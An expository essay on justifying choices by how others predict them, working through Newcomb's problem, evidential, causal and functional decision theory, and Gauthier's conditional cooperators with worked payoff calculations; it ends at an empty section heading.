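# Justifying a choice by how others will predict it, and when that reasoning fails

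## What it means to justify a choice by how others predict it

People sometimes justify a choice by how others treat those who would make it. Suppose a friend tells you a secret. You would enjoy passing it on, and you are fairly sure your friend would never find out. You keep it to yourself anyway, and when someone asks why, you answer that your friend would not have confided in someone who passes secrets on. You are appealing to what your friend expected of you before you chose, and to how you benefited from that expectation, rather than to a promise or the risk of getting caught.

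Prediction-based justification means defending a choice by the good responses you get because others expect you to make it. The label is descriptive, as this kind of argument has no established name. A predictor, loosely, is anyone or anything, such as your friend, that forms an expectation about your choice and acts on it. Predictors can be wrong. The ideas come from ethics, game theory and above all decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims.

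Numbers make the argument easier to inspect. Let hearing the secret be worth 10 to you, and passing it on a further 3.

| | Your friend tells you | Your friend says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You would keep the secret | 10 | 0 |
| You would pass it on | 13 | 0 |

Once your friend has told you a secret, passing it on is worth 13 to you and keeping it is worth 10. But a friend who predicts people perfectly never confides in someone who would talk, so people who would keep the secret get 10 and people who would pass it on get 0. Most of the disagreement about prediction-based justification is over which of these comparisons should guide you once you know the secret and could still pass it on.

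The theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, offers a rule that favours the keeper. He normally chooses by weighing the consequences of each act. To choose with integrity, he does the same, but pretends that picking an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. The secret is one of his examples. If you imagine passing it on, you must also imagine that your friend knew you would, in which case you would never have heard it, and you lose 10 to gain 3. Christiano admits that this is odd to imagine, since the effect runs backwards in time and contradicts what you have already seen. He answers that you should decide as if you did not yet know whether your friend would tell you.

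Christiano offers the rule as an approximation. People form expectations from past dealings, reputation and the like, and he thinks these together recommend much the same conduct as the rule does. Sometimes they do not. If two people win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 20, the rule taken literally would let you pick 17 with full confidence, because your picking it makes the other person know that you pick 17. Christiano says he would not reason that way. In a comment six years later he still broadly endorsed the post, though with less conviction and more awareness of how it was complicated and incomplete. The rule assumes that a predictor exists, is never wrong and has a good opinion worth having, and each of these assumptions needs support in a real case.

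### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Someone forms an expectation about your choice. Your friend wonders, before speaking, whether you will keep the secret.
2. The expectation depends on what you would choose. Had you been going to pass the secret on, your friend would have expected that.
3. The response to the expectation outweighs the cost of the act. Hearing the secret brings 10, and keeping it costs you the 3 you could have had by talking.
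4. You cannot seem one way and act another. If you could pass for a keeper and then talk, you would collect 13.

Dependence does not entirely rule out a gap between how you seem and how you act. Your friend's expectation may follow your sincere intentions on Monday, and you may still change your mind on Tuesday.

Each premise needs its own test. The premise that someone has formed an expectation is most doubtful in situations nobody has met before, so those are the cases to check. The test for dependence is whether the forecast would have been different if you had been going to choose differently, which is harder to answer once you know the forecast. The comparison of 10 with 3 assumes a friend who always guesses right, so testing it requires calculating how accurate the guess must be. It also assumes that the friend means you well, and cases where predictors threaten or punish test that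 assumption. The test for the premise about seeming one way and acting another is whether the argument still holds when nobody will find out what you did.

Two people can agree that all four premises hold and still disagree about whether you should keep the secret, because they disagree about what it means to choose well. Philosophers have debated this question using a more clearly defined case than friendship.

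### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. Two boxes are in front of you. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has now gone, and you know all of this.

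| | She forecast one box | She forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The million corresponds to hearing the secret, and the thousand to passing it on. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always get a million, while people who take both nearly always get a thousand. The two cases differ because you know whether your friend told you the secret but can't see into the opaque box, and under some theories that knowledge changes the verdict.

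### Three rules for choosing

Three decision theories compete over the case, and all of them start from the same formula. The expected utility of an act is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome is if you perform the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is how much you value each one. The theories differ over the meaning of "if". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out the difference using a case where the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

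Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act that, once you learn you have done it, gives the best expectation of how the world is. "If" becomes an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Learning that you took one box would make you 99% confident that it was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that you took both would make you 99% confident that the opaque box was empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger figure when they discuss EDT. It is a slip, and they give the correct $990,000 when the same sum comes up again under their own theory.)

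Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

where do(a) means that you imagine setting the act to *a*, let everything the act causes change with it, and hold the rest of the world as it was. Your choice does not cause the contents of the box. So let *p* be the probability that the box is full, whatever you think that is. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of *p*, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

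Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as an improvement on both, is the rule: choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. The formula keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to something else:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × U(o)

The predictor made her forecast by modelling how you decide, so when you imagine your procedure giving a different answer, you also have to imagine her model giving that answer, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. The expected value is again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so a functional decision theorist takes one.

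EDT and FDT yield the same figures here, but they differ in the smoking lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares set it in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the standard version of EDT, an evidential decision theorist refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, as does a causal one. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it would be the same however that reasoning came out. The prediction-based argument therefore fits FDT most naturally, because under FDT a good response counts in favour of an act only where the response depends on how you decide.

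Functional decision theory (FDT) has weak foundations. To apply it, you need a map of everything that would change if your decision procedure gave another answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to construct such a map from observation. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The map is easy to guess when the predictor simulates you, but when a friend predicts you from your face and a few old stories, it is not obvious that your decision procedure appears on the map at all. A leading journal published a paper on FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), but the theory remains a minority position with determined critics. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, asked for major revisions, and thinks the account is wrong.

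### Why the dispute persists

One-boxers can point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality by offering better options to people who will choose badly among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist may hold that it is rational to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. By the same reasoning, in the secret example you would do well to become someone who keeps secrets, because people would then tell you theirs. Once you had heard one, though, you would do better still by passing it on. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this position unstable. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance, it should be rational simply to act as though you had.

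How much the taunt proves depends on how far an agent's decision theory affects the forecast. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares what followers of each theory would earn on average. Followers of EDT take one box and give up a sure $1,000, so they come out ahead only if following EDT instead of CDT lowers the chance of a "both boxes" forecast by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the agent's theory makes no difference to the forecast, followers of CDT earn $1,000 more. So the riches of one-boxers support the prediction-based argument exactly when its dependence premise holds.

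*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking two boxes. It presents a series of problems, free of science fiction, that runs from a smoking case through a version where every participant faces the same prediction to Newcomb's problem itself. It argues that CDT gives the right answer throughout, and it challenges anyone who disagrees about the last problem to identify where in the series the disagreement begins. A defender of FDT can reply that it begins where a prediction about you in particular replaces a shared one. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2020 survey reported in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

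### Reputation and copies

Ordinary concern for reputation is easy to mistake for a prediction-based justification. Suppose you keep the secret because your friend might find out and tell you nothing next time. If the next secret is also worth 10, and talking would lose you that secret with probability *q*, then your expected loss from talking is 10 × *q*, and you should keep quiet whenever *q* exceeds 0.3. A causal decision theorist accepts this reasoning because talking would cause the future loss. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (online 2022) uses the difference between the two justifications to explain why people's intuitions about the boxes diverge. On its account, taking one box is right if the game repeats indefinitely, and taking both is right if the parties have no later dealings.

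A prediction-based justification has to hold without counting future effects such as reputation. Andrew Critch makes this explicit in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, written a year after Christiano's post. Critch argues that whenever someone sizes you up and decides to trust you, you are in a fuzzy version of Newcomb's problem, and you may have reason to deserve the trust even if betraying it wouldn't hurt your reputation. Christiano, by contrast, counts reputation among his reasons for integrity. That gives his practical advice more support, but it also means that someone can agree with the advice while rejecting the prediction-based part of the case for it.

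The argument also resembles the case for cooperating with a copy of yourself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. The theories divide as before, with causal decision theorists defecting and evidential and functional decision theorists cooperating.

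David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Newcomb's problem requires only a process that could have warranted a prediction, he reasoned, even if no one makes one, and a replica's choice is such a process. Lewis would defect in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed this claim that the problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis against him.

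Even if Lewis is right about the structure of the decision, you would justify your choice differently in the two cases. Your twin faced the same choice as you, knowing that you were her twin, and she cooperated because she reasoned the same way, not to reward you for what she expected of you. To defend cooperating with her, you therefore need evidence that the two of you reason alike. You can defend keeping your friend's secret even if the two of you are nothing alike, but you need evidence about what your friend could tell about you and did as a result.

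## Does the prediction depend on what you choose?

The first step in applying the argument to a real case is to identify who formed an expectation about you, when they formed it, and what evidence they had. Suppose your friend decided to confide in you on Monday evening. She had known you for ten years, your sister had told her a few things about you, and she had watched your face while she hinted that she had something to tell. The question for each piece of evidence is whether it would have been any different if you had been going to pass the secret on.

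A tracking predictor would have made a different forecast if you had been going to choose differently. A statistical predictor forecasts from a trait, such as nationality, that your choice does not alter. Either can have an excellent record, so you cannot tell from the record alone which you are facing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by extending their comparison with calculators. Two calculators that agree on a sum, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, may also both be pink, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A fault in one calculator weakens the link between their answers without removing it, and an imperfect model of you does the same to the link between your choice and the prediction.

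Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a thought experiment that can be used as a practical check, in which you could have bound yourself to an act before the forecast. A causal decision theorist would sign a contract to take one box before Newcomb's predictor made her prediction, because signing would raise the chance of getting the million. She would not sign a contract to give up smoking in the lesion case, because the lesion is there whether she signs or not. In your friend's case, the check is whether she would have noticed any difference if you had sworn off gossip last week. If she would not have, she is not tracking you. If she would have, she still may not be tracking your choice, because she might notice an oath but miss a private decision.

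### Adding up the influences

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano lists some of the influences on what people expect of him: their dealings with him, their dealings with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he might do, and their attempts to read his character from his body language and what he says. He argues that all the influences must in some sense add up to 100%, and that nearly all of them give him a reason to act with integrity. This is his argument for choosing as if his choice determined what people expect of him.

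The trouble is that the percentages measure how much people rely on each influence, and not how far each would have changed with the choice. To find how much an expectation depends on your choice, you need both:

D = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight your friend gives to influence *i*. The shift, sᵢ, is how much higher that influence would put your chance of keeping the secret, on a scale from 0 to 1, if you were going to keep it than if you were going to pass it on. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be.

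| What your friend goes on | Weight | Shift | Weight × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your past record | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People like you | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Reading your manner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.18 |

The weights add up to 1, as Christiano requires, and the dependence is 0.18. It would be 1 only if every shift were 1. Suppose the probability that your friend confides in you equals her expectation that you will keep her secret. If you are someone who would talk, you lose 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 in secrets you would otherwise have heard, and you gain up to 3 from passing secrets on. Under Christiano's rule, taken literally, the loss would be 10.

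The shifts are open to dispute. A causal decision theorist sets all of them to 0, because your friend formed her expectation before you chose. I have given your past record a shift of 0 because your earlier conduct is over and you know what it was. A functional decision theorist might object that your earlier choices came from the same decision procedure, so if you imagine it giving a different answer now, you should imagine it giving a different answer then. Schwarz raises this as a problem for functional decision theory. He points out that if you may not hold the procedure's answers to other problems fixed when you suppose a different answer to one, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

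The shift for people like you depends on correlation. Your choice did not cause theirs, and it is evidence of what they did only to the extent that they reason as you do. Christiano counts this as a reason for integrity, but grants that some of his reasons carry no weight for a causal decision theorist. In his comment six years later, he had become more sympathetic to "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that such correlations give you a reason to cooperate even with distant strangers.

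His best reply is that the sum leaves out the future. Today's choice cannot change the record your friend sees today, but it will be part of the record she sees after that. Suppose she judges you by your last ten dealings, weighted equally. Today's choice will then make up a tenth of your record on each of the next ten occasions, which adds up to a full shift of 1. That restores the record's whole weight of 0.4 and brings the total to 0.58. Your conduct also affects what people expect of others like you. If you care about those others as much as about yourself, the same reasoning adds up to another 0.4, for a total of 0.98.

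That is close to 100%, but only by coincidence. The effects on present and future expectations are separate, so their sum could be more than 1 or much less. The added amounts also assume that your friend learns what you did, that the two of you have ten more dealings, and that as much is at stake in those as in this one. If she never finds out, the total is back to 0.18. The amounts added for future dealings are ordinary reputation effects, which a causal decision theorist already accepts. Christiano says the strength of each influence varies wildly between people and cases, which is a good reason to do the sum each time.

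### Forecasting by nationality

Some predictors have a total of 0 and are still usually right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor may know only your nationality. Suppose 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody English. She is right about 90% of people in each nation. Here is what happens to 100 people from each nation.

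| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
| English | 10 people get $0 each | 90 people get $1,000 each |

People who took one box averaged $900,000, and people who took both averaged $101,000. But everyone who took one box, Scottish or English, would have received $1,000 more by taking both, because the prediction was based on nationality, which their choice of boxes doesn't change.

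One might expect an evidential decision theorist to go by the averages and take one box. She would if she had forgotten where she came from. Learning that she had taken one box would then make her 90% confident that she was Scottish, and her expectations would be the same $900,000 and $101,000. But EDT works with probabilities given everything you know, and people usually know their nationality. For a Scot,

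P(full | one box, Scottish) = P(full | both boxes, Scottish) = 1

Once you know your nationality, learning what you chose gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. A Scottish evidential decision theorist compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and an English one compares $0 with $1,000, so each takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. FDT also recommends taking both boxes, because your nationality does not depend on the output of your decision procedure.

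MacAskill objects that FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor only needs to beat chance, so she might go by your nationality or your past behaviour, or she might paint the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. None of these methods involves anything like running your algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. MacAskill considers the reply that taking both is correct in such cases, but he thinks that accepting it gives up much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

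I think the table supports the reply. A Scot who leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing in return, and EDT, which makes no reference to algorithms, also recommends taking it. People who favour one box are probably assuming that the forecast would have been different if they had chosen differently, which the usual telling of the story allows. The predictor's accuracy also depends on Scots not reasoning this way. If every Scot did so and took both boxes, while the predictor went on filling boxes by nationality, she would be wrong about all the Scots, and with equal numbers from each nation her accuracy would fall from 90% to 45%.

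If you know what a predictor bases her prediction on, you also know what could have improved it for you. If she judges nationality by ear, an English participant can profit by faking a Scottish accent before she makes her prediction, and he should then still take both boxes.

Even a prediction based on nationality could depend a little on your choice. Abram Demski, defending FDT in a reply to MacAskill's critique, imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale and that this is connected with why you, a Scot, take both boxes. If you suppose you had reasoned your way to one box instead, you might have to suppose they had too. With the figures above, the share of Scots taking one box would then rise from 90% to 100%, but the predictor would still fill the box for all of them. Your friend's expectation comes in degrees, so it could shift if people like you behaved differently.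 The shift of 0.2 in my calculation would be right if a fifth of the people she judged you by reasoned as you do.

Screening-off may also apply well beyond nationality. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that EDT can be combined with the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Once you have noticed the craving, smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so it is no longer bad news. The same reasoning makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor relied on beliefs and desires you can find in yourself. On this defence, your choice is evidence of the forecast only if the predictor picked up something about you that you could not learn before choosing. A friend who sees in your face a weakness you are unaware of has done this, but a friend who knows only that you kept nine of the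 last ten secrets has not, because you know that too.

### From a trait to a simulation

Predictors in Newcomb's problem differ in how much their forecast depends on your decision-making. If the predictor goes by nationality, the forecast doesn't depend on your decision-making at all, so FDT takes both boxes. If the predictor runs a complete simulation of you, the simulation reaches the same conclusion you do, so FDT takes one box. A shrewd person with a good instinct for people falls somewhere in between.

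Pragmatic FDT, a 2026 variant of the theory, usually recommends taking both boxes against the shrewd human and expecting her to have predicted it. You would like her to know that you will take one box if she is perceptive enough to tell that you will, and both boxes otherwise. This policy is hard to convey to someone predicting from a hunch, although people who know each other well may manage it.

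I doubt this advice for Newcomb's payoffs, because a shift of 0.001 in the forecast is enough to offset the $1,000 you give up. If a judge of character tracks you only as well as your friend does, at 0.18, being someone who takes one box is worth an extra 0.18 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $179,000 on average. Taking both is better only if she hardly tracks you at all, or if you can look like someone who takes one box and then take both. The better choice depends on the payoffs as well as on the predictor. The secret is worth 10 and passing it on is worth 3, so a hunch has to track you much more closely there before keeping the secret is better.

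The verdict would change back for an agent who could reliably tell whether she was in the simulation. She would take one box inside it and both boxes outside it.

MacAskill objects that FDT's verdict changes at an arbitrary point. He begins with a physical process, something like the lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in it. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so you should take both boxes. He then adds a person who examines the process, sees that it will make you take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one box now that an agent is predicting your choice, though the money still depends on the same process. He asks what happens if this person barely understands what she is doing, or if the process gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some stage a tiny physical change has to reverse FDT's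 recommendation.

Demski answers that every decision theory has such reversals. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can make the first the better choice. CDT's advice can reverse in the same way when you are unsure which of two causal structures you are in. Another comment on MacAskill's critique applies this to Newcomb's problem. To put numbers on it, let *p* be the probability that you face a perfect tracking predictor, and otherwise let something like a lesion determine whether the box is full. The gain from taking one box rises smoothly with *p* and passes zero at the same 0.001, and only the recommended act changes suddenly.

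A third commenter denies that adding a person should change FDT's advice. The added person reads a process that was in place before your decision and did not depend on it, so she is a statistical predictor, however clever she is. I think this answers MacAskill's first example. His gradually changing process is harder to answer, because you may know exactly what it is like at each stage, which leaves no *p* to vary. FDT's advice avoids a sudden jump only if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens dependence without eliminating it, but they do not explain how to measure the dependence that remains.

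### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether the predictor ran your algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one would not and omits it where the ordinary one would show it. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator calculates the answer and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign the other way round, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines which is true. If the same holds for the predictor, FDT gives no definite advice.

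He adds that on almost all accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure. If so, imagining that your procedure gave a different answer would mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, and that this is enough for FDT. Two processes are isomorphic in this sense if you can reversibly relabel the inputs and outputs of one to get the behaviour of the other. For the calculators, the relabelling adds or removes a minus sign. Pragmatic FDT builds a procedure on this idea and drops the question of whether two algorithms are really the same.

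1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for parts of the world that are probably isomorphic to your own decision-making, using ordinary evidence.
3. For each candidate, find the way of deciding that would be worth most if the matching process decided likewise. Weight that value by the probability that the match is real, and for the remaining probability assume that the world is as it was in step 1.
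4. If the best of these is worth more than the act from step 1, adopt it. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

Suppose you are 90% sure that Newcomb's predictor simulated you, and in your causal reasoning you treat the opaque box as equally likely to be full or empty. In step 1, taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. In step 3, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, so you take one box. If you face the predictor who goes by nationality, you find in step 2 that the prediction doesn't depend on your choice, because nationality doesn't vary with how people decide, so you take both boxes.

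The evidence in step 2 ranges from easy to difficult. An exact copy of you is an obvious match, and so is one program running on two machines. Two sorting programs may work differently inside and still return the same lists. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough if a low offer is all that matters. When you can't look inside a process, you can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from yours. You can also test a predictor with an impressive record by paying a randomly chosen half of the participants to decide to take only one box before she makes her forecasts, then checking whether the forecasts change. Those of the predictor who goes by nationality would not.

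This answers the example of the US economy well enough, since nobody has found a usable match there. It works less well for single encounters. When each process has only two possible outputs, relabelling is too easy, because you can pair "keeps the secret" with "confides" or as easily with "says nothing". You need many cases, or a good understanding of how the predictor works, to tell a real match from a coincidence. The procedure also makes the right choice depend on how good you are at finding matches, so two people in the same position may be right to choose differently. Your friend's hunch is at most a loose match for your deliberation. If you can't find a match you trust, step 4 returns you to CDT, and you pass the secret on.

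Another gap in Step 3 is the assumption that your decision would also settle what the matching process did. Critics said FDT needed a justification for this assumption. The procedure would fail if a predictor rewarded you for choosing whatever you ranked second.

### Supposing that a function gave a different answer

If your decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function and it returns "keep the secret" in this situation, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To evaluate revealing the secret under FDT, you ask what would have happened if the function had returned something else, but it could not have. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from something impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

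Schwarz points out that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if the function had returned "take both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million, and even a round square. He also doubts that your beliefs would still obey the laws of probability after you revised them to fit such a supposition. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world where a simple sum came out differently might not even contain atoms.

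Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. FDT also requires answering only a narrow question, how a predictor's forecast would change, which people do fairly well. Their reply gives some reason to think that workable rules of thumb exist, but no way to decide between two that disagree. Demski concedes that the problem would look damning if some rival theory could avoid it. He thinks none can, although he later withdrew one of his arguments for that.

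You can avoid the impossible supposition in most human cases. Schwarz asks why you shouldn't instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses to talk, which is possible because such agents exist. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function you actually use, which could not have given a different answer, or it can mean whichever function you use, which could have been a different one. Kocurek thinks the second meaning suits nearly everyone, because people rarely know which function describes how they decide. On this reading, FDT still recommends taking one box and smoking. Kocurek favours CDT himself, so he has no stake in defending FDT.

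Kocurek suggests that some agents might know their own function, such as a person after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or an artificial agent with access to its source code, which is the case that first motivated FDT. For these agents, he proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean. The theorist keeps a separate set of logical terms whose meanings stay fixed, and the probabilities still obey the usual laws. Kocurek acknowledges that this theory is incomplete. There are vastly many ways to reinterpret a supposition, and people consider only a few of them reasonable.

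Kocurek's second meaning is enough for the secret example. You ask what your friend would have noticed if you had been the kind of person who reveals secrets. You keep the causes of your character as they were and change only its effects, such as a pause before you answer her, or how readily you tell her other people's news. Changing the causes too, for example by imagining a different childhood after which you never met her, would be like letting the lesion vary with the decision to smoke.

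## How accurate the prediction has to be, and how accurate people are

Even if your friend's prediction tracks your choice, it may be too inaccurate for you to benefit from keeping her secret. How accurate she has to be depends on two rates. The hit rate, *h*, is the chance that others treat you as trustworthy if you are, and the false rate, *f*, is the chance that they do so if you are not. For your friend, the difference *h* − *f* is the dependence of 0.18 calculated above. Both rates have to be for you in particular, because a statistical predictor can have a large difference between the two rates across a population and no difference for any one person in it.

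### The boxes and the secret

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever way you choose. By the sums that EDT and FDT share, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is better when

a > (1 − a) + 0.001, that is, when a > 0.5005.

A predictor barely better than a coin toss would be accurate enough, because the sure $1,000 is so small compared with the million. With a sure prize S and a large prize L, the required accuracy is (L + S) / 2L, which approaches 100% as S approaches L. If the predictor errs more often in one direction than the other, the condition becomes h − f > S/L, where S/L is the 0.001 shift mentioned earlier.

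The secret works a little differently. Someone who keeps secrets hears yours with probability *h* and gets 10. Someone who talks hears it with probability *f* and gets 13. Keeping secrets pays when

10 × h > 13 × f, that is, when h/f > 1.3.

If your friend confides in keepers 80% of the time and in talkers 50% of the time, keepers average 8 and talkers 6.5, so keeping is better. If she confides in talkers 70% of the time, they average 9.1 and talking is better. If she is equally accurate about keepers and talkers, keeping is better only when she is right more than 13/23 of the time, or about 57%.

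Whether keeping a secret pays depends on the ratio between the rates at which your friend confides in keepers and in talkers, while Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between the predictor's two rates. This is because you can take the $1,000 whatever the predictor did, but you can only pass on a secret you have heard. The earlier comparison, which set a loss of 1.8 against a gain of up to 3, therefore needs correcting. The gain is 3 × f, where f is the false rate, the rate at which your friend confides in talkers. With a dependence of 0.18, keeping pays if f is below 0.6. A wary friend with rates of 0.58 and 0.40 gives keepers 5.8 and talkers 5.2, while a trusting one with rates of 0.95 and 0.77 gives keepers 9.5 and talkers about 10. This reason for deserving your friend's trust gets weaker the more readily she trusts people, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to base the ethics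 of friendship on it.

A good record can also mislead. If 90% of the people in a village keep secrets and your friend confides in everybody, she is right about 90% of the people she trusts. But she always confides in both secret-keepers and talkers, so both her rates are 1 and a talker collects 13 every time.

All of these calculations compare being a keeper with being a talker before your friend decides whether to speak. After she has spoken, you are again choosing between 10 and 13, and neither rate affects that comparison.

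### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

In the secret example, only your friend has to judge someone, and only she can be betrayed. In many dealings, both sides judge each other and both can get hurt. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from self-interest, the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how accurate people would have to be in such dealings. Esmaeili (2021) goes through the derivation in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*.

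Two strangers play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, and mutual defection gives each 1/3. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever gives the highest payoff at the time, which here means always defecting. A "constrained maximiser", or conditional cooperator, cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier calls people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but sometimes make mistakes.

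He needs three probabilities. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet and so cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a conditional cooperator fails to spot a defector, who then exploits her. Everyone starts from the 1/3 that mutual defection brings. A conditional cooperator gains a further 1/3 whenever she and another recognise each other, and loses her 1/3 whenever a defector takes her in:

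Conditional cooperator: 1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3

A defector gains 2/3 each time he exploits someone:

Defector: 1/3 + r × q × 2/3

Setting the first expression above the second, cancelling the thirds and dividing through by r × q gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r, which simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Mutual recognition must be more likely than exploitation by |
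|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 1 |
| 25% | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.1 to 1 |

In an evenly divided population, for example, recognition 60% of the time and exploitation 20% of the time leaves both dispositions with exactly 0.4. The ratio can never fall to 2 or below, because exploiting someone gains twice as much as cooperating with them. For other payoffs, with *c* for mutual cooperation and *d* for mutual defection on the same scale from 0 to 1, the condition is

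p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + ((1 − r)/r) × d/(c − d).

The dependence on *r* creates a threshold. If people recognise each other well enough for a ratio of 4, conditional cooperation leaves a person better off once more than a third of the population practises it, and worse off below that. So Gauthier's argument gives someone a reason to be decent in a decent society, but not in a society of cheats.

Joseph Heath argues in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) that the condition is more demanding than Gauthier suggests. Players must be able to detect dispositions, and how well each player does this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Heath also corrects an earlier version of Gauthier's argument, which held that a conditional cooperator does better than a defector because she has some chance of cooperating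 and a defector has none. Heath points out that this chance must be high enough to outweigh the risk that others will exploit her.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) repairs the derivation to allow for accidental exploitation, then argues that it works only for a single chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as a fixed fact about the world. If everyone else is also using the formula to choose a disposition, *r* depends on what they all conclude, which can't be determined from the formula alone. This may matter less for ordinary readers of Gauthier's book, since most people they meet formed their characters long ago without using the formula.

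### Emotions as signals

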